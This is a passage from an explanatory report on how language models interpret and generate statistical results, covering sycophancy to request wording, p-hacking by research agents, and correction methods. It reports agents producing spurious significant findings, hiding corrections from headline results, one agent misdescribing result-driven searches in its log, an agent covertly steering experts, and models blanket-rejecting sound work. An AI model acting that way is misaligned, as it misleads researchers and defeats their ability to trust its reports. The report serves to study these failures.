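| Qwen3 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.54 |

The instruction to verify consistency lowered every model's trust in valid statistics too, and Sonnet 4.5's trust fell slightly more for valid statistics than for altered ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism.

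The checklist widened the gap in trust between altered and valid statistics in all six models. It lowered GPT-5.4's trust by 0.22 for altered statistics but only 0.04 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley regard the checklist as unrealistic because whoever writes it must know which flaws to expect. But comparing an interval's width with the sample size makes sense for almost any study, so a company could put that check in an assistant's standing instructions.

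Blanket scepticism also appears when models read whole papers. According to *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one of them did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. A warning that appears on nearly every paper doesn't help readers tell which ones to distrust. When Yang and Wang let models mark a problem as "flawed" and asked them to name the defect, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 valid problems, down from 24. Opus 5 improved on both counts, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

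### From chat messages to medical papers

A workplace chat is a poor stand-in for the scientific literature. In Pradhan and Goley's threads, only the analyst described a method, so relying on the analyst was often sensible. Every paper in a set of trials has a methods section, and a reader can check an odd interval against the patient counts in the tables. Papers also contain far more text, which could make the flaw easier for an assistant to miss.

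The closest test with real papers concerns a different error, counting one trial twice. Researchers often publish several papers about the same trial. If an assistant combined two reports of the larger Drug A trial as if they were separate trials, the p-value would fall from 0.011 to 0.0003 and the interval would shrink from 1.8–14.2 points to 3.6–12.4, even though the data included no additional patients.

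Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with trials of treatments for migraine, asthma and kidney disease. When asked which of two new papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 always identified the right one. But when they gave it the second report of the original trial and asked it to assess the evidence, it always counted that report as independent support.

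Krishna and colleagues labelled each report with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. On two further topics, GPT-5.5's double counting fell from four answers in five to none, and it still gave full credit to the independent trial. Two small models kept double counting. The test covers only a few topics, but it suggests that telling a model exactly what to do with the evidence may work better than telling it to be critical.

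Tests of complete research tools, which search for papers as well as combine them, have found bigger problems than this. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked eight systems thousands of questions from Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, combining how many of its facts the review supported with how many of the review's conclusions it covered. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. Consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, which could find the reviews, scored between 0.361 and 0.522. The scoring is harsh, because a true statement that isn't in the review counts against the answer. Two medical experts also agreed on only 69% of judgments about whether the review supported a fact.

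*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested open models on recent Cochrane reviews and found that they tended to overstate the conclusions even when given the review. Neither benchmark included a paper with a planted impossible interval, so they don't show how often a research tool would rely on one.

A few lines of code can do some of this checking, such as testing whether an estimate lies inside its interval, whether the interval is far too narrow for the sample, or whether a permutation p-value is below its lowest possible value. The automated review tool in *meta-pipe* (2026) runs range and consistency checks on the numbers that a model extracts, though the model can still take them from the wrong table. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found that models almost never extracted a complete record of a result correctly,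 partly because they attached numbers to the wrong analysis.

Code also cannot detect an invented statistic if the other reported numbers are consistent with it. If the investment analyst had invented the 75% but reported an interval of 73.3% to 76.7%, every check would have passed.

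## How the wording of a request changes the reading of results

An assistant can also misreport results when every number it receives is sound, because users seldom ask neutral questions. A researcher may ask for the good news after a year on a trial, or for the harshest possible criticism before peer review. Language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which is called *sycophancy*. Most tests of it have used opinions, advice or factual questions. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether a user's request also changes what a model says a fixed set of statistics means.

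### Four results and four requests

Balani and Panda invented an experiment that compared a way of prompting a language model with a control, and wrote four summaries of it with different results. One of the outcomes was a similarity score.

| Kind of result | Cases | Difference in similarity score (95% interval) | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 120 | 0.192 (0.171 to 0.213) | The method makes a difference |
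| Confounded result | 120 | −0.045 (−0.062 to −0.029) | The length of the answers explains the difference |
| Well-powered null | 120 | −0.001 (−0.006 to 0.004) | Any difference is tiny |
| Underpowered null | 24 | −0.072 (−0.171 to 0.024) | The study can't tell |

Neither null result is significant, but the interval for the underpowered one is about 20 times as wide as the other. Reporting "no real difference" is fair for the result with the narrower interval, but is the no-effect error for the underpowered one.

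Each summary went to the model with one of four requests. The neutral request asked what the data showed, and the honest one asked for a plain, objective assessment. The critical one told the model to be "as brutally critical as possible" and not to look for positive interpretations. The fourth told it to search for any sign of significance and make a persuasive case for it. No request asked for a false statement. Balani and Panda ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) compared all 480 responses with the correct reading. This is the share of responses it marked as factually wrong.

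| Request | Real effect | Confounded result | Well-powered null | Underpowered null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Honest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Brutally critical | 97% | 0% | 7% | 70% |
| Search for significance | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Given the critical request, the model called the real effect suspect, though it didn't deny that the effect was in the data. It cited the sample size, the similar effects across all four task families, and the experiment's use of the same model as a judge.

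The 100% is more surprising because most responses to the request to find something positive in the underpowered null correctly declined and pointed out the small sample. But they then called the result a clean or credible null, which is a stronger claim than 24 cases can support. The model seems to have avoided a positive interpretation so strongly that it made the no-effect error. A separate check found that only 5 of the 480 responses presented results too favourably, so asking for a persuasive positive case almost never produced one.

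Balani and Panda write that these two cells account for nearly all the factual errors; they hold 59 of the 88. Another 21 came from the critical request applied to the underpowered null, so requests for harsh criticism caused more errors in total than requests to search for significance.

### How far to trust the scores

Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested or the judge, so readers can't tell whether the results describe a current assistant or an old one. There is also no reason to assume that another model would behave the same way.

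The judge applied Balani and Panda's reading of each summary, and they report no human check of its marks. Some of the marks contradict each other. At least 81 of the 88 responses marked factually wrong were also labelled "tone-only shifted", a label meant for responses that were essentially correct in their conclusion and slanted only in their language. The judge may have used the label for any slanted language, but then the tone scores don't measure what their name suggests.

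The judge was also strict. A human examiner might have given partial credit to a response that called the underpowered result a "credible null" but warned about the sample size, since the warning corrects the error. Whether calling a real effect suspect should count as an error is also debatable, since the user had forbidden positive interpretations. The complaint about similar effects may even have been fair, because real effects rarely come out so alike in four kinds of task, and Balani and Panda had made up these results.

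The model may have scored perfectly on the confounded result just by repeating a flag in the summaries. The flag showed whether each finding survived a check on answer length, and for this result it was FALSE in all four families. The flag for the underpowered null was UNCLEAR, but the model still overstated that result.

### A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁵

The study's own statistics contain a useful lesson about assumptions. For the underpowered null, Balani and Panda compare 30 errors in 30 responses (search for significance) with 1 in 30 (neutral) and report p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵. That number is

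(1/30)³⁰ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵,

the probability of 30 errors in a row if the model's error rate is exactly 1 in 30. But 1 in 30 is only an estimate from 30 neutral responses. The 95% interval for the true neutral rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. At 17%, the probability of 30 errors in a row is about 10⁻²³, more than a billion trillion times larger.

The other headline comparison, 29 errors against none on the real effect, comes with p = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵. No errors in the neutral group means an estimated rate of zero, and with a true rate of zero even one error would be impossible and the p-value would be 0. The reported figure fits a baseline of 0.0001, which Balani and Panda never mention:

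30 × 0.0001²⁹ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵.

With a baseline of 0.001, the same formula gives about 10⁻⁸⁶, and with 0.01 it gives about 10⁻⁵⁷. The data are identical each time, so most of those zeros come from the arbitrary choice of baseline. Zero errors in 30 responses is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12%.

Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by treating both groups as samples. In the first comparison, 31 of the 60 responses were wrong. If the request made no difference, any 31 of the 60 were equally likely to be the wrong ones, and there are about 1.14 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose them. Only 30 of those ways put 30 errors in one group and 1 in the other, and another 30 do the reverse, so

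p = 60 / (1.14 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The second comparison gives the same answer, because 29 errors against none is the same split as 30 against 1 with errors and correct answers swapped. In S-values, the evidence falls from 147 and 380 bits to 51 bits for both comparisons.

The choice of method doesn't change the conclusion for a difference as large as 97% against 0%, but it matters for smaller ones. Balani and Panda write that the confounded result was the only one for which no request differed significantly from the neutral one. That implies they counted the critical request's 2 errors against 0 on the well-powered null as significant. Testing against a baseline of 0.0001 gives p of about 0.000004, while Fisher's test gives 0.49.

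On the underpowered null, the model made 4 errors in 30 responses to the honest request and 1 in 30 to the neutral one. Fisher's test gives p = 0.35 for this difference, so 60 responses are too few to show that the honest request does harm. Treating the neutral error rate as exactly 1 in 30 gives p = 0.017, and a reader might then conclude that asking for honesty backfires, as adding the American Statistical Association's principles did in McShane's experiment. The honest request may still well do harm, since it included an instruction to state disappointing results plainly and its responses averaged 1.6 hedging words, compared with 6.8 for the neutral request.

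Balani and Panda also report a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷² for the whole table and conclude that the effect of a request depends on the kind of result, but the test doesn't address that claim. Its null hypothesis is that all 16 cells have the same error rate, so it would also reject if each request added the same number of errors to every kind of result. Their conclusion is still right, and the table shows it without a test, because the critical request produced 97% errors on the real effect and none on the confounded result.

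All 30 responses in a cell described the same summary, so even a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ is evidence only about how the model handles that summary, not underpowered results in general. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which tested whether models give in to user pressure, avoided this problem by resampling whole questions and keeping all the conversations about a question together, so its intervals reflect how much questions differ. Balani and Panda can't do this because they used only one summary of each kind.

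### Leading questions about real trials

In the largest related experiment, *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used real evidence and milder wording. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews and asked pairs of opposite questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Another model judged whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

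Answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, while answers to the same positive question asked twice agreed 76.2% of the time. So leading wording caused about one extra disagreement in every 24 pairs, but nearly a quarter of pairs disagreed even when the wording stayed the same. The 4.2-point difference is small, but with thousands of pairs it has p < 0.001.

The gap grew in longer conversations, where the user mentioned a friend's good or bad experience and online testimonials, asked for confirmation, and finally thanked the model for advice it may never have given. Agreement in these conversations was 70.7% for opposite conversations and 78.4% for repeated ones. These figures don't show which way the answers moved, so some models may have been pushing back against the user.

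Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that wording affects accuracy. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (2025), models answered health questions correctly less often when the wording contradicted the evidence than when it was neutral. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model solved fewer probability problems when the user added a wrong answer with a plausible justification.

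A four-point gap and a 97% error rate don't really conflict, because "Does X not work?" hints at an answer, while Balani and Panda's critical request rules out half of the possible answers. A model that follows the critical request lists weaknesses, and the harm comes when someone reads that list as an overall judgment.

### Asking for harsh criticism

Researchers often ask for harsh criticism because they distrust praise, and they have some reason to. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge 1,099 machine-learning research proposals and graded their judgments against peer reviewers' scores. With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. When told to assume that a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9%.

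But the models' recognition of sound proposals fell from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so its verdicts did not distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals, up from 28%, while still approving 66% of the sound ones. The reviewers' judgments are an imperfect answer key because the reviewers had seen the finished papers and the models had not, but that can't explain why GPT-5.4 rejected everything.

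Harsh criticism need not distort the result. An assistant asked to attack the larger Drug A trial could write this (an invented answer):

> The case for switching to Drug A is weak. The data are compatible with an advantage as small as 1.8 percentage points, which may not be worth the cost. This is a single trial, and if the true advantage is 4 points, only about a quarter of repeat trials this size would be statistically significant. I also can't tell whether the researchers tried other analyses first. None of this shows that the drugs are equal. More patients recovered on Drug A, 52% against 44%, and the data fit an 8-point advantage much better than no difference.

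Assistants tend to leave out the last two sentences when the request is critical. A user who wants criticism can ask for the estimate and interval before the criticism, so that the answer at least includes the result.

### When the user objects

Some users push back only after they have read the answer. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT a set of chemistry results she had verified and five altered versions of it. After each first answer, she sent a message saying, without evidence, that a teaching assistant had found something wrong with the results.

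ChatGPT had noticed three of the five errors unprompted and found the other two after the message. In one of those two, it corrected a wrong unit but kept a conclusion based on it. On the verified results, it raised speculative concerns, though its calculation stayed correct. Six conversations are too few to measure the effect well, but they illustrate why it is hard to learn from asking "are you sure?", because ChatGPT responded with a new complaint whether or not anything was wrong.

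A user's objections can also make a model withdraw a correct criticism. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that models that had correctly called a causal claim flawed often endorsed it when the user challenged them. For p-values, the equivalent would be an assistant agreeing that a small trial proves two drugs equal because the user keeps insisting that it does.

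Newer models may be less swayed by a request's wording. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites benchmark results showing less sycophancy in the newest models, and conflicting evidence on whether users who claim authority have more influence. Nobody seems to have repeated Balani and Panda's test on a named current model. The evidence is mixed for assistants that run the analysis as well as explain it. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found that the most capable models' estimates often moved furthest towards the result a user said they wanted. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced published effects about equally often whether the prompt was neutral, trusting or sceptical.

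## P-values from AI agents that choose the analysis

An AI agent that runs the analysis chooses which result to describe, whereas an assistant that explains a fixed result can only slant the description. Suppose the factory mix-up put the same pill in the Drug A and Drug B bottles, and an agent compares the two groups on 30 unrelated outcomes, from headaches to hours of sleep. Each test has a 95% chance of giving a p-value above 0.05, so the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The agent has a 79% chance of finding at least one significant difference between the groups, even though they took identical pills.

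In half of such trials, the smallest of the 30 p-values is 0.023 or lower, and in 28% it is 0.011 or lower. The stated meaning of 0.011, which requires a single test chosen in advance, doesn't apply to the smallest of 30 p-values.

Researchers could always try many analyses of the same dataset, but it took them days. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit about 100 statistical models to a dataset in roughly 15 minutes for about $1.68.

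An AI agent can search through many comparisons without being asked to. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, a real behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent checked every pair of variables and reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Even nine unrelated variables would form 36 pairs, and the smallest of the 36 p-values would fall below 0.019 about half the time.

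### Why the number of tries is a poor guide

The 79% figure is correct only if the 30 tests are independent, but an agent usually tries variations on one analysis, and their results tend to agree. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models searched for the best way to adjust the analysis of an experiment whose treatment had no effect. Each saw the p-value of every version over ten rounds. Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. The models reported one in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, about double the 5% that a reader would expect.

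An agent can also make a p-value invalid by looking at the data before choosing a test, even if it runs very few tests. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example with two possible analyses and no real effects. The agent picks the first analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise picks the second. It therefore usually picks the first when p is small and rarely when p is large.

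Under the null hypothesis, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time. The probability that it picks this analysis and that p is at most some value u is

u − u²/2.

Dividing by one half gives 2u − u², the probability that p is at most u given that the agent picked this analysis. For u = 0.05, this is 0.0975. A mild preference for the better-looking of two analyses nearly doubles the false positive rate, even though each test was correct and the agent reported its result accurately.

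### What agents do when somebody wants a finding

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data behind published null results. The agents' estimates stayed stable when the researchers pressed directly for significant results, but one reframing of the request led the agents to search for larger estimates. According to Miao and colleagues, this study and a similar one show that explicit prompting can make agents inflate results, while ordinary requests, including ones that hint at an answer, shift the results only modestly.

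Gunsilius and colleagues found much less restraint later in 2026. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants. The agents received nine outcomes, each measured at 6 and 12 months. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, but also encouraged the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

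Testing 18 independent outcomes once each would produce a significant result about 60% of the time. Luna reached 98%, so it must have searched further, through subgroups or different adjustments. Luna also reported a significant result in 97% of datasets built from three published economics studies by shuffling or inventing the treatment, so the simplicity of the simulated data does not explain the 98%.

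The freedom to choose among analyses probably explains part of the contrast with Asher's results. The codebook for the simulated trial fixed the general method but left the outcome, follow-up time, subgroup and exact model to the agent. Agents can also report false positives without the word "compelling" in their instructions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four agents with neutral instructions looked for variables that predict financial returns, and they reported success in 16% to 44% of the samples in which nothing predicted returns. A standard test that adjusts for the number of variables gave a false positive in 8% of those samples.

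Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reported a significant finding in 74% of the trials with no effects, behaved very differently on another task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents the data from a famous 1994 study, which surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most compelling finding, because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had still taken about 30 looks at the data, but repeated runs showed no sign that the results influenced which analysis it reported. It sometimes recognised the study, but it behaved the same way when the researchers disguised the data.

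Beliefs written into the prompt have a less lasting influence. Miao and colleagues told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold one of two opposing views on a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and then to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over ten rounds. In one case, an agent from each group found essentially the same negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as a possible result of differences between countries and kept adjusting. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, they reproduced the split with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

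### Counting the tests

The oldest remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and Holm's version does the same to the smallest p-value. If an agent reports Drug A's p-value of 0.011 as the best of 30 tests, the corrected p-value is 0.33. The evidence against the null hypothesis falls from 6.5 bits to 1.6 bits.

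The agents often make this correction without being asked. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But Bonferroni and Holm guarantee a low error rate only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported, and Sol listed only the ones it happened to run. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran it again on random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and it settled on 129 different analyses across these runs. Multiplying 0.027 by 38 or more already gives the maximum p-value of 1, so correcting for a complete list would make any modest finding nonsignificant, whether or not it was real.

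The agents also tend to put the correction where readers won't see it. In the simulated trials, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests, but none of the four agents returned the corrected p-value as its headline result. Among reports with a significant finding, 31% to 85%, depending on the agent, opened without giving a concrete reason to doubt it. An assistant that summarises such a report from its opening would pass on the uncorrected p-value.

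### Choosing before the data arrive

A second approach stops the agent from testing an analysis on the data that suggested it. In the ten-round experiment on adjustments, the researchers split the data into batches and made the model commit to its analysis for each batch before they revealed that batch. The same eleven models then reported false positives in 5.4% to 7.9% of the experiments. When the researchers ran all of these analyses on the complete data and kept the most significant, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Since the analyses were the same, the protection had come from committing to each one before seeing its data.

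Splitting data makes real effects harder to detect, because each test uses only part of the sample. In the study of financial returns, a test on data held back from the agents kept false positives to 5% or less, but with the commercial agents it detected a weak real predictor only 25% to 28% of the time.

Researchers who collect their own data can preregister by publicly recording their analysis plan before the data exist. This fails when a language model produces the data, for instance by labelling thousands of documents, because a researcher can try many prompts on an existing model and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompt, the settings, the test and a list of eligible model families, then running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so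 that researchers cannot tune the prompt to that model before registering.

They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people eat less on the second of two ordinary days, which is half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a "hack" if it pushed the answer at least three percentage points in the researcher's favour. Hacks failed on the next model 73.9% of the time for the reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries. In their preregistered test, 7 combinations had hacked the previous model and 6 of them failed on the new one, Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 42% to nearly 100%.

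The food-diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random on 100 pairs of days would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Such a lucky result would vanish on a second run about 69% of the time, whether or not the model was new. Thomas and colleagues note that a significant result would need 59%, and they report that the protection remained substantial in several stress tests. But more than a quarter of the hacks still carried over, so the method reduces p-hacking without preventing it.

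### Running the agent again

Gunsilius and colleagues leave the agent free to search and correct the p-value afterwards. Their method uses the fact that an agent, unlike a researcher, can be reset and given the same task with no memory of the first attempt. It goes like this:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, together with the code that produced it.
2. The researchers draw many random subsets of the data and run that code on each. They separate the subsets on which the p-value is as small as the reported one, or smaller, from the rest.
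3. They give subsets from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and record how often each copy chooses the same analysis again.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, its choice did not depend on how good the result looked, and the reported p-value stands. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value is too small. The corrected value is

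p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

where a is the share of favourable subsets on which the agent chose the analysis again and b is the share of unfavourable ones. Among all the datasets that would lead the agent to this analysis, the formula gives the fraction that would look at least this good if there were no effect.

On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis again on 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is therefore

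0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

The correction was far larger in the simulated trials, where Luna returned to its original analysis on 10.1% of the favourable subsets and 0.31% of the others. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.02 becomes about 0.40. Across the trials, the correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

The corrected test also misses real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues built in an effect that a single planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test found an effect in 49.5% of trials. In 12 of those 99 trials, the agent had chosen an outcome that the programme did not affect.

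The method also has practical limits. The minimum-wage example took 3,000 extra runs. In 19 of the 99 trials without effects, no copy of the agent chose the original analysis again, so there was nothing to calculate. Gunsilius and colleagues count such findings as not significant. They also assume that the agent accurately describes what it did and that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing a result. If a researcher asks three times and keeps the best answer, the replays cannot reproduce that choice.

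### Comparing a result with its alternatives

Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. They have agents with opposing and neutral views run many analyses of the same question, discard those with major errors and line up the results. The *m-value* shows how unusual a reported result is in that line-up:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below it, share at or above it).

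An m-value of 0.03 means the result is among the most extreme 3% of analyses that a competent analyst might have run. For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed the check, and their results ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so one interval shows much less than half of the uncertainty.

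An m-value cannot replace a p-value, because a typical result can still come from chance or from a shared bias. The m-value also depends on which agents produced the comparison group, and adding agents with extreme views makes extreme results look normal. The methods can give very different results, as three claims that Gunsilius and colleagues examined show.

| Claim and agent | Reported p-value | Corrected by the agent for its own count of tests | Corrected by replaying the agent | m-value |
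|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration lowers support for helping the unemployed (GPT-6-Luna) | 0.012 | | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| Minimum wage raised employment (GPT-6-Luna) | 0.025 | none given | 0.043 | |
| Minimum wage raised employment (GPT-6.1-Sol) | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.053 | |

In the immigration example, Luna wrote in its log that running the other regressions was a "breadth check" and not a decision driven by results. The replays showed that Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis when the p-value looked as good as the reported one. The m-value did not detect this because most analyses of these data give a negative result, and Luna's was not unusual among them.

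### Will many agents make research worse?

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% used coding agents. The company's later study, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), found that regular use of coding agents among quantitative social scientists had doubled to 40% by October. It also randomly gave 400 researchers access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. Six months later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

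Researchers with access were also more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39% versus 28%), which repeat an analysis in different ways. Running these checks is good practice if researchers report all of them, but reporting only the best one is p-hacking.

Colquhoun's example has 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. The table applies the false positive rates from the experiments above to the 900 that don't. It generously assumes that the agents asked for a compelling finding detect all 100 drugs that work.

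| Who analyses the data | False positive rate | Useless drugs that look effective | Working drugs detected | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with one planned test | 5% | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| A model that adjusts one analysis for ten rounds | about 11% | 99 | 80 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked for a compelling finding | 54% | 486 | 100 | 83% |
| GPT-6-Luna, asked for a compelling finding | 98% | 882 | 100 | 90% |

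The last two rows are a worst case, because a drug trial with one outcome fixed in advance leaves much less room to search. Journals make the problem worse by preferring significant results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Most of these articles predate coding agents, so journals already preferred significant results before agents could produce them.

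### Do agents make research more uniform?

Another fear is that everyone will use the same few models and get the same answers, including the same mistakes. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They used a task from an earlier project, in which 73 teams of researchers analyzed the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They had Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5) do the task 20 times each and compared the runs with 20 of the human teams.

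The agents used a variety of methods. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many estimates as Codex. No agent's statistical model exactly matched a human team's. The estimates were mostly similar, and the most common result in all three groups was a confidence interval that included zero.

But Claude Code's estimates did slant negative. Among the human teams' estimates, 22% were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive, compared with 19% and 4% for Claude Code. One team with that slant matters little, but if thousands of researchers used the same agent, the slant would spread across a whole field and look like agreement among many independent studies. Claude Code's estimates may equally be closer to the truth than the human teams', and a single research question isn't enough to tell.

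The agents' conclusions were less stable than their estimates. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. The agent mostly left out the rule for turning the estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. Someone who read only the conclusion could not notice this, as with the requests that changed interpretations of fixed results.

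Human experts may not catch this either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an agent. At each decision, the agent secretly favoured one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, and 77% repeated its arguments when explaining their reasons. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were reasonable, so the experiment did not test whether specialists would adopt an error, but it does show how an agent's interpretation of a result could enter a paper under a researcher's name.

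A misread p-value in an AI-written paper could reach the next generation of models. *PseudoBench* (2026) asked seven research agents to write papers supporting 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a perpetual motion machine, and they almost never refused. The average time per paper ranged from three and a half to fourteen minutes. The researchers warn that such papers could end up in training data or in other agents' search results. They tested only the writing, and nobody seems to have traced a misread p-value from an AI-written paper into the literature and back into a model.

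### The case that agents reduce errors

The usual alternative to an agent is a person, and people do much of this badly. Models in 2025 rejected nearly all the standard misreadings when the prompt supplied the context, whereas most statistics teachers accepted at least one. People also p-hack, and they leave no log of the analyses they tried. Miao and colleagues compared human teams' significant results with the agents' range of analyses. They found that 40% of the human results fell in the most extreme 5% of that range, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. This comparison favors the agents, because their analyses defined the range.

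Agents are also good at finding mistakes that people miss. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code correctly completed 93.4% of the reproduction tasks from 54 papers, and Codex completed 62.1%. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026), Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran an automated check on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, more than any team of people would have checked. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Some flags can be trivial mismatches, so this does not mean that 78% of the articles are wrong.

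In a study by Alizadeh and colleagues, the agents could not match one entry in a published table because the entry was wrong. The table gave a coefficient two stars, marking it as highly significant, but its z of 2.458 (p = 0.014) justified only one, as the agents reported.

Dedicated error-checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of known errors in policy papers that a model could find, which rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026. A checker this good could remove many wrong intervals and mislabelled tests from the literature, at least if it doesn't raise too many false alarms, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

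Selection is harder to detect, because a p-hacked analysis may contain no error. Strong models reviewed the analyses that GPT-6-Luna ran on the minimum-wage data and judged 98.5% of them sound, or 99.5% after a second model audited the verdicts, although Luna had chosen among them partly by p-value. Two out of three human experts likewise passed 78% of the analyses by Miao's agents, even though the agents had reached opposite conclusions. If an agent reports p = 0.011 for Drug A after 30 analyses, all competent, a reviewer who sees only the final paper has nothing to object to. The agent can automatically save a log of the other 29 for the reviewer to check.

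## How to test an assistant's explanations

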